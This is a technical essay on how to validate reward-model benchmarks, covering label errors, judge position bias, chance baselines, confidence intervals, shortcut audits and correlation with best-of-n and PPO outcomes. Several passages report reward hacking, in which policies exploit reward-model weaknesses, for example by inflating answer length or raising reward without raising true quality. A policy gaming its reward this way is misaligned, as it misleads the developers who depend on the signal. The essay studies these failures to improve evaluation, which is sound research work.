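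Each added response also needs a label, which is another chance for error. If each label has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 4.0% of pairs and 7.8% of sets of four contain at least one wrong label. Labeling a correct response as rejected is especially harmful, because a good reward model may rank that response first and fail the item. Such labeling errors may be one reason Land and Bikel flagged a larger share of RewardBench 2 than of the original RewardBench.

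### Asking a judge to choose or to rate

An LLM judge can read all four responses together and name the best, or rate each one alone. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes a typical prompt for choosing, in which the judge is told to write a short explanation and then give the position of the best response in the list. For rating, Malik and colleagues had the judge score each response from 1 to 10 and used the scores as rewards.

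Judges often gave several responses the same rating, so Malik and colleagues awarded partial credit. If the correct response and one wrong response both get 8 and the others get less, the judge earns half a point. A three-way tie that includes the correct response earns 0.33, and a four-way tie earns 0.25. A judge that gives every response a 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. The Allen Institute for AI's leaderboard describes a stricter rule for reward models, which must score the chosen response higher than all three others. The difference rarely matters because reward models give finely graded scores that seldom tie.

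Choosing takes one call to the judge per item, and rating takes four. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses six calls to compare the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones in both orders, and counts a win only if the chosen response beats all three.

A judge that chooses among responses can compare their details directly, but the order of the responses can affect its verdict. Rating each response separately avoids this and produces the individual scores that reinforcement learning usually needs. However, the judge can miss a difference it would have noticed with the responses side by side. The code from the Allen Institute for AI has judges choose by default but requires ratings for Ties, where a prompt can have more than 20 responses.

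The launch results use whichever method gave each judge the higher score. This slightly favors judges over reward models, because the scores from two equally good methods will differ by chance and only the higher one counts. A developer should compare candidates using the method they plan to use.

When exactly one response in four is correct, it is often the odd one out, like the single refusal in the tattoo item or the single "acute" in the triangle item. A judge choosing among the four could use this cue, which separate ratings don't provide, to pick the correct response without knowing why it is right. A judge that picks the majority answer would get such items wrong. Adding items with two or three correct responses, and accepting any of them, would make both shortcuts less reliable.

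## Scoring fairly and testing whether a trivial rule would pass

An LLM judge that reads two responses side by side may favor the first or the second regardless of content. A reward model avoids this position bias because it scores each response separately. To control for the bias in judges, Tan and colleagues show them every JudgeBench pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judge earns the point if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. It earns nothing for contradictory verdicts or two ties.

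### What a judge earns by guessing

This rule lowers the chance level for some judges but not for others. The table shows the expected scores of five judges whose choices don't depend on correctness.

| What the judge does | One order, chosen at random | Both orders, JudgeBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh between the two responses | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses afresh among first, second and tie | 33% | 33% |
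| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% |
| Always calls a tie | 0% | 0% |
| Gives each response a random score and keeps it | 50% | 50% |

If a judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the correct response both times, guessing independently each time succeeds on 25% of pairs. Always picking the first response succeeds on none, because the choice changes when the order is swapped. A scorer that gives each response a random but fixed score prefers the same response in either order, so it still succeeds on 50% of pairs on average. Reward models also give each response a fixed score, so their chance baseline is 50%.

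Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare every score with 50%. They describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with the simplest prompt as no better than random guessing, and most of the judges fine-tuned for the task as significantly below the random baseline. Two of these judges, JudgeLM-33B and AutoJ, scored 35.7% and 36.6%, above the expected score for fresh guessing. Only JudgeLM-7B, at 25.1%, matches fresh guessing.

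GPT-4o's 50.9% is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how GPT-4o failed the other 49.1% of pairs. If it consistently chose the wrong response in all of them, it did no better than a scorer that gives each response a random but fixed score. If it contradicted itself on 40% of pairs and was consistently wrong on only 9.1%, its consistent choices were right more than five times as often as they were wrong. A benchmark should therefore report how often each judge was consistently right, consistently wrong and inconsistent.

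### Comparing judges with reward models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, and Tan and colleagues call their accuracy comparable. But only Claude can lose points for contradicting itself when the order of the responses is swapped. Leaving ties aside, Claude's average accuracy over the two orders is 64.3% plus half the share of pairs on which it contradicted itself, so it lies between 64.3% and 82.1%.

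The scoring rule also affects the finding that models write programs better than they judge them, because a judge must be right in both orders to get credit, while a solver only has to be right once. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding questions and scored 59.5% as a judge, but its average judging accuracy over both orders could be as high as 79.8%. Llama 3.1 405B's could be as high as 75.0%, compared with 66.7% for solving. For Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro, even the highest possible average judging accuracy is below their solving accuracy.

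The strict rule, which counts only stable verdicts, still makes sense for a developer who labels training data with a judge, because they can't rely on a verdict that changes with the order. For comparisons with reward models, a fairer score is the average over both orders, with half credit for a tie. Every judge in the table above would then score 50%.

Frick and colleagues use less compute in PPE by showing each pair only once, in a random order. Random guessing then scores 50% for both judges and reward models. However, a judge that always picks the first response also scores 50%, so the score doesn't show whether a weak judge lacks knowledge or has a strong position bias.

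Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, but four rotations are enough to put each response in each position once. Averaging accuracy over the four rotations keeps chance at 25%, whereas requiring all four verdicts to be correct would lower it to 0.4% for a judge that guesses independently each time.

How ties are scored also matters in sets of four. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long responses, marks a judge wrong on an item if any rejected response gets the same rating as the chosen one. A judge that rates everything 7 would score 0% under this rule, but 25% under RewardBench 2's partial credit. Long-form RewardBench uses sets of four for most subjects and pairs for reasoning, so a random scorer would average about 32% overall.

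A score near chance can come from a formatting failure. When Huang and colleagues had Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B select the best of four responses, it scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing, but 68.8% of its replies were invalid. Assuming those were scored as wrong, about 80% of its valid replies were correct. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting on pairs of responses.

### How far a score can move by chance

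A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its designer could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For n independent items and an accuracy p, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to JudgeBench at an accuracy of 50%, where the margin is widest.

| Subset | Pairs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 350 | ±5.2 points |
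| Knowledge | 154 | ±7.9 points |
| Reasoning | 98 | ±9.9 points |
| Mathematics | 56 | ±13.1 points |
| Coding | 42 | ±15.1 points |

On the full set, GPT-4o's 56.6% and Llama 3.1 405B's 56.9% are one pair apart.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, and the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval handles such cases better:

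$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For a score of 42 out of 42, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.6% to 100%, so a perfect score on this subset is compatible with a true error rate of about 8%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can serve individual users' preferences, and reports Wilson intervals for six models. With 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area, the margins are about ±3 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the rankings are statistically robust. The intervals support this for the weakest model, which trails the next by more than eight points on lifestyle questions, but not for the top three, whose accuracies on the same questions are 71.8%, 71.0% and 70.6%.

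Two models can still differ in quality when their intervals overlap. Both models judged the same pairs, so the pairs where only one was right are more informative. On JudgeBench, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got 225 pairs right and GRM-Gemma-2B got 208. If only one was right on about 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is roughly √100 = 10 pairs, and a lead of 17 could be luck. If only one was right on about 40, the standard error is 6.3 pairs and the lead is fairly convincing. Readers can make this calculation if each model's verdict on every pair is published.

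QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7% over the six equally weighted domains of RewardBench 2, with a margin of error of about ±2.2 points if we treat the Ties score as a simple proportion. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the items but contribute nearly 90% of the average's sampling variance. Adding items to those domains would therefore reduce the margin of error far more than adding them to Focus or Safety.

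### Several comparisons from one prompt

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but RM-Bench draws all nine comparisons for a prompt from the same six texts. A reward model that can't distinguish superposition from entanglement has that weakness in every comparison about Schrödinger's cat.

If m comparisons share a prompt and their results have an average correlation ρ, they are worth about as much as

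$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. With m = 9 and ρ = 0.5, that is 1.8 items instead of nine. For a set of 129 prompts, treating all 1,161 comparisons as independent gives a margin of ±2.9 points at 50% accuracy. Allowing for the correlation widens it to ±6.4.

A designer can account for the correlation between results from the same prompt without knowing its value, ρ. They can average the nine results for each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages, or resample whole prompts many times and measure how much the total varies. PPE also needs one of these methods because it takes five pairs from each prompt's 32 responses. Its programming set has roughly 500 prompts and 2,500 pairs, so the margin of error at a score of 50% is between about ±2 and ±4 points, depending on ρ.

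### An audit for shortcuts

A narrow margin of error doesn't show that a benchmark tests correctness. If a reward model could pass by counting words, a larger test set would only measure the word counting more precisely. Designers can check for this before release:

1. Score four rules on every subset: the longest response wins, the shortest wins, the one with the most Markdown wins, and the one that refuses wins. Break ties at random.
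2. Compare each result with the chance level for the format. On pairs, a score far below 50% is as bad as one far above it, because the opposite rule would get the remaining pairs right.
3. Allow for the number of tests. With 20 tests and a 95% margin, about one harmless rule will look suspicious by luck. A limit of three standard errors avoids most false alarms.
4. Train a small classifier on the responses without the prompts, and test it on items from prompts that it has not seen.
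5. Publish the results next to those of the reward models.

On sets of four responses, the designer has to test a rule and its opposite separately, because if the longest response is never correct, the shortest may not be correct especially often. A model can still use length to beat chance by ruling out the longest response and guessing among the other three, which scores 33% instead of 25%.

A trivial rule's score also helps in interpreting the other results. Suppose the shorter response is correct in 69% of pairs, and a reward model is right on 90% of those pairs but only 38% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 74%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 64%, a better estimate of what it would score if length didn't predict correctness.

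### What a length rule scores

PPE includes the longest-wins rule under the name NaiveVerbosityModel. Its results on user votes confirm that it favors longer responses, since it agreed with only 6.1% of voters where the shorter response won. It scored 31% on the MBPP-Plus programming pairs, so a rule that picks the shorter response would score 69%. That would beat nearly all the trained reward models and all six judge setups, which scored at most 58%.

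Averaging would hide the problem. Over all five of PPE's correctness benchmarks, the shortest-wins rule would score about 54%, which looks harmless.

The longest-wins rule agreed with 59.8% of the full set of user votes, beating five trained reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 56.6%. But when Frick and colleagues used each scorer's choices to rank the 20 language models behind the responses, Skywork's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, while the length rule's had only 0.34. A trivial rule can therefore do well on one metric and badly on another, so the audit should cover every metric the benchmark reports.

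Running a rule that always picks the longer response shows how often length alone matches the labels. Average lengths don't show this, since a few very long responses can shift them. In Long-form RewardBench, chosen responses are longer on average in all five subsets, for example 1,463 tokens against 1,013 in question answering. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily indicate a verbosity bias, because longer responses often contain more useful information. That is a reasonable defense of the labels, but a reward model could still match them by counting tokens.

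Another rule to test is always choosing the response from the model with the best overall record. In the same benchmark, many chosen responses come from large proprietary models, and most rejected ones come from smaller models. The rule's accuracy would show how well a reward model could predict the labels just by identifying which model wrote each response.

### A rule that prefers refusals

The Safety set of RewardBench 2 needs a different check, because each item has one noncompliant response and three compliant ones. Malik and colleagues sampled the responses from 12 models and had GPT-4o use rubrics adapted from CoCoNot to judge whether each complied. They also checked every item by hand.

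A rule that always recognized the noncompliant response would score 100%, or slightly less if some labels are wrong. A simpler rule that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss some partial refusals. If it found 80% of the chosen responses, never flagged a rejected one, and guessed on the remaining items, it would score about 90%.

Leading models scored between 88% and 97% on this set, which could reflect either good judgment or a simple preference for refusals. Malik and colleagues found that training on the Skywork preference data helped with safety. A reward model based on Tulu 3 8B scored 88.0% when trained on the Skywork data and 81.1% when trained on the Tulu data. These scores don't distinguish between better recognition of danger and a stronger preference for refusals. Low scores can be misleading too, because the providers of some commercial judges may have blocked the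 more sensitive requests.

Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous would help, but the mix of refusals and compliant responses within each item also matters. Suppose half the items have one correct refusal and three compliant responses, and the other half have one correct helpful answer and three refusals. A rule that always picks a refusal would still score 50%, twice the chance level. If every item had two refusals and two compliant responses, the rule would be right half the time when a refusal is correct and never otherwise, which averages 25%. In items where a refusal is correct, the other refusal would need a fault of its own, such as giving a false reason or revealing the dangerous information anyway.

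### A classifier that never sees the prompt

Hand-written rules catch only the cues a designer thinks of, while a trained classifier can combine many weak ones. The classifier should be simple. A large language model may recognize a false statement about quantum physics without seeing the question, so its success wouldn't show that style gives away the label. A classifier limited to sentence length, punctuation and common words such as "the" and "but" can't draw on that knowledge. If it beats chance on unseen prompts, style predicts the label.

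Ma and colleagues ran this test as part of an unusually thorough check of Personalized RewardBench. Both responses in each of its 2,830 pairs are supposed to be good, but only the chosen one meets a particular user's needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response with instructions to address a list of those needs, and the rejected one with instructions to avoid them. These instructions could also have made the responses differ in style.

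One of their classifiers used the frequencies of 150 function words. The other used five measurements: response length, number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. They trained both on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 65.0% across the three subject areas, and Ma and colleagues conclude that you can't reliably identify the chosen response from style.

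On arts and entertainment questions, the function-word classifier scores 65.0%, higher than nine of the 17 general-purpose reward models and judges in the main results. Chance is 50%, so style does carry some information. The comparison favors the classifier because it trained on pairs from the same benchmark. But if its 65% is the accuracy of labeling single responses, choosing the more likely response in each pair would raise it to about 71%, assuming normally distributed scores.

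Reward models may not use the cues that let a classifier succeed, so Ma and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase every response. The accuracies of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that they don't depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase can preserve length and sentence count. Rerunning the style classifiers on the new text would show whether the cues are gone. The accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from those elsewhere in the paper by up to 6.6 points, three times the largest effect of the paraphrase.

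Their third check measured shared vocabulary with ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1. Chosen and rejected responses had an overlap of about 0.4, so their wording is fairly similar, though they could still differ in length or tone. Chosen responses also shared more words with the list of the user's needs (0.30 to 0.34) than rejected ones did (0.18 to 0.21), so a rule that picks the response sharing more words with the list is also worth testing. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response 97.8% to 99.1% of the time when it received the list, and the rule's accuracy would help show how much of this requires understanding.

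Another useful baseline is a model's score when essential information is withheld. In the main results, the reward models did not see the user's profile or needs, yet the best reached 76%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. A difference in general quality may also help explain it, since their human raters gave chosen responses an average of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. A model can therefore score well above chance by recognizing general quality. There is evidence that it can judge what a particular user needs only if it scores higher with the profile than without it.

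## Checking that the score predicts how useful a reward model is

A benchmark can have correct labels, balanced styles and no shortcuts, and still be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. The direct way to check this is to use reward models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones produce better results. Researchers usually summarize the relationship with a Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if results rise in a straight line with scores, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if results fall in a straight line as scores rise.

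### Two kinds of result

Checking a benchmark against best-of-n selection takes little compute, because every reward model can score the same stored responses. Checking it against reinforcement learning requires training a separate policy with each reward model and then evaluating that policy.

The two checks can give different results because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning use reward scores differently. Best-of-n selection keeps only the top-scoring response, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 5. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap also matters because it determines how hard the algorithm pushes the policy toward a response. The policy also changes during training, so the reward model has to score responses that the original policy would rarely have written. If a rare kind of bad response earns a high reward, it may seldom appear among the 16 samples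 in best-of-16 selection, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to produce it on every prompt.

### Four policies and twelve data points

Liu and colleagues checked RM-Bench against four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset. Each reward model had been used to train a policy from the same 13-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies were tested on mathematics and reasoning, programming, and safety. RM-Bench scores correlated with the policies' results at r = 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with r = 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the scores and results were unrelated.

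These p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of three task areas. The three points from one reward model are not independent, since they come from the same training run. With only four independent points, RM-Bench's r = 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to 0.99. Even if all 12 points were independent, the intervals would run from −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The experiment can't show that RM-Bench is the better predictor, or that either benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is.

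The choice of metric adds more doubt. Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers to programming questions tend to share one style. That is reasonable, but with so few data points, a different choice could change the correlation a lot. A designer should therefore fix the metrics before seeing the results. Liu and colleagues also warn that the correlation may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or settings. In a separate check, they found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores did better at best-of-n selection on programming and mathematics problems.

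### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

For PPE, Frick and colleagues trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, and had people judge them. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. The nine policies were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and users cast 12,190 votes.

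| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's checked pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before training* | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
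| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of about ±10 points. Only the top four of the nine policies were clearly better than the starting model. The first policy scored 44 points higher than the last, which means that users would prefer it in about 56% of contests between the two.

Accuracy on PPE's set of user votes was the best predictor, with r = 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

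Accuracy on responses checked by programs predicted the votes less well. The rounded averages in the table correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.60, or about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five correctness benchmarks.

How well a reward model ranked whole language models had a near-zero correlation with the quality of the policies trained on it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 language models almost exactly as the voters did, but it produced one of the weakest policies. Frick and colleagues think this is because training depends on many individual comparisons, which a ranking of models averages away.

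RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. However, Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the comparison covers only a narrow range at the top and doesn't show that a low score is a good sign. Within that range, small differences in score may reflect noise or tuning toward the benchmark.

The correlation of 0.77 for user votes also needs caution, because with nine reward models its 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. In addition, most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations as PPE's test votes, and the outcome was measured with another set of Arena votes. This shared source makes a high correlation easier to get.

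DPO also puts little optimization pressure on the reward model. The reward model scores only one batch of responses, which the policy generates before training, so the policy has little chance to learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### The same reward models in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 both ways. For best-of-16 selection, they tested 113 reward models, some public and some their own, on responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT to prompts from seven benchmarks. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. Of the six domains in RewardBench 2, Factuality was the most predictive. Math was especially predictive on mathematics and programming tasks, while Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the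 seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

The 0.87 correlation applies to a generator that makes many mistakes. Malik and colleagues had tried stronger models, but too many of their 16 responses were correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. A developer who selects among a strong policy's responses may therefore see a weaker correlation.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by how they were made. The last two columns cover different tasks, so their values are comparable only within a column.

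| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

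The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. Above about 50, a higher RewardBench 2 score did not visibly improve the policy.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and were the best at selecting responses, but they were among the worst for PPO. The top scorer, at 72.6%, raised the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model trained on deliberately reversed labels, which scored 22.1%, did almost as well, with 54.2.

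As a result, the correlation depends heavily on which reward models are included. In the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. On the remaining 14 models, the original RewardBench and RM-Bench also correlate negatively with PPO results, at −0.81 and −0.72, so the negative correlation isn't specific to RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 still correlates positively with best-of-16 results on these 14 models, at 0.65.

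### Why a shared lineage may matter

Malik and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Even models with the same base can be mismatched, such as Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Reward models built on a later stage of Tulu worked well with the early-stage Tulu policy, so the reward model and policy don't need to start from identical weights. Training prompts also matter, since the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data lagged behind too.

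The cause is still unclear. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They had also found that reward models tend to give higher scores to text from models in their own lineage, so a Llama-based reward model may steer a Tulu policy toward patterns that don't improve it.

Because every run started from the same Tulu policy, the experiment can't show whether the Llama-based reward models did worse because they were mismatched with the policy or because they are weaker in general. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would settle this. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better with that policy and the Tulu-based ones should do worse.

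Malik and colleagues recommend that developers copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Developers would train on the same kind of data but start from a model in the policy's lineage.

### Accurate rankings with too little difference in reward

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the policy's average for that prompt and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. If all the likely responses get nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

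Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is the average squared distance of a response's reward from the policy's mean reward:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

They proved a lower limit on the time t that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. If V is the average reward variance of the starting policy over the training prompts, then

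$$t \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where C depends on other features of the policy and the training. The limit applies to the reward model's own score and also to the true quality of the responses.

Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and P is the best, followed by Q, R and S.

| Reward model | P | Q | R | S | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
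| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 of 6 | 0.125 |

Model A ranks the answers perfectly, and B gets two pairs wrong. But B's variance is 1,000 times as large, so A's minimum training time is ten times as long. B quickly steers the policy away from the two bad answers, although the policy will eventually favor Q over P.

Multiplying all of A's rewards by 30 would fix this example, and researchers normally put rewards on a common scale before comparing variances. But rescaling doesn't help if A uses most of its range on responses the policy never writes, such as gibberish, and gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy does write.

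To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using ArmoRM as the true standard of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. A sixth was a version of ArmoRM altered to have smaller gaps between scores but the same rankings. The table shows two of the five, along with the altered model and ArmoRM.

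| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, even the true standard was less effective than a learned reward model with higher variance. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while accuracy was negatively correlated with it. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

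These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues say this partly explains the negative result for accuracy. They also found that accuracy matters more as training continues, because policies trained with inaccurate reward models stop improving sooner and can get worse.

Since variance depends on the policy, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several small policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most reward by its own measure, but the true quality of their responses did not rise with that reward. Low variance on Tulu's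 responses could also help explain why the Llama-based reward models did so poorly in PPO.

None of this affects best-of-n selection, where a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one, however small the gaps between its scores.

### Similar accuracy, different over-optimization

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how closely accuracy and usefulness are linked when the true standard is known. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model in turn served as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

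$$\text{share achieved} = \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized with the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy optimized with the true standard. If π₀ scores 1.0, π scores 2.5 and π* scores 3.0, the share is 1.5/2.0, or 75%.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. True reward hardly fell as optimization became stronger when one model was used as the standard, but eventually fell for nearly every reward model when another was used. Accuracy weights all errors equally, whereas optimization selects for those that earn a high reward.

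Wen and colleagues found that using the policy's own responses in a test did not consistently improve how well the test predicted a reward model's usefulness. For best-of-n selection, the rank correlation was 0.64 with the policy's own responses, 0.70 with responses from Vicuna 7B and 0.75 with RewardBench's original ones. For PPO, the figures were 0.65, 0.53 and 0.61, in the same order.

Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy. The two experiments varied different things. Random label errors probably make a reward model less accurate on responses from any model, so almost any test set will reveal the problem. A reward model that wasn't trained on responses like the policy's can fail on those alone. Public reward models differ in their training data,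 so they are closer to the ones in Razin's experiment.

The quality of the test responses mattered more in Wen's experiment. For best-of-n selection, the most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy toward better responses, so the reward model has to distinguish between good ones.

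Accuracy also predicted results better when the benchmark prompts were similar to those in the downstream test. For best-of-n selection on mathematics problems, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on other categories reached at most 0.34. After PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15. Replacing or rewording a growing share of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO.

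Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed annotation budget, extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### Attempts at a better predictor

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes an alternative to plain accuracy that weights each ranking error by its expected harm to the policy in training, since some errors do no harm and some even help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

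*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Plain accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, correlated only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that also checks the written reasons correlated 0.95. All the reward models had a plain accuracy between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with policy performance. The result still suggests that a right verdict for a wrong reason is of little use in training. The score that checks reasons has no direct equivalent for ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

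### Do style-resistant reward models make policies less biased?

Liu and colleagues found that, across their four reward models, higher Hard accuracy in chat went with matching policies whose scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, held up better after a correction for length and Markdown. The relation was similar on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Both comparisons use the same four reward models, whose Hard accuracies are very unevenly spread (52.8%, 20.2%, 15.9% and 12.6%). Only the model trained on Anthropic's dialogues showed any resistance to elaborate wrong answers, so the trend mostly reflects the difference between one policy and the other three. The reward models' training datasets also differ in content and in who labeled them, and either difference could have affected the policies.

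*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on ArenaHard with style control. It also scored about 3% higher on AIME25, a mathematics competition, but results on code hardly changed. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't always produce policies with higher ArenaHard scores, and *Nemotron-Cascade* says that how easily a policy can exploit the reward model matters more. But the larger reward model was probably better in other ways too, so the policy may not have improved because of the reward model's resistance to length.

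The BiasReducer experiment isolates the effect of style better because it compared edited and unedited versions of the same reward model. The edited version led to shorter answers of similar quality. Together, these results make it likely that a reward model less biased toward long answers produces a less wordy policy. The evidence for Markdown is weaker, and these experiments provide no evidence about tone or expressions of confidence.

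### What to run, and with how many reward models

A designer should start with best-of-n selection, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The generator has to be wrong often enough that the reward model must choose between right and wrong answers, and the prompts should not overlap with the benchmark's. The designer should then run reinforcement learning with a smaller group of reward models, keeping the training settings the same. Training at least two policies from different lineages, each with reward models from every lineage, would show whether lineage changes the ranking. Ma and colleagues validated Personalized RewardBench against both best-of-n selection and PPO, and report that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks.

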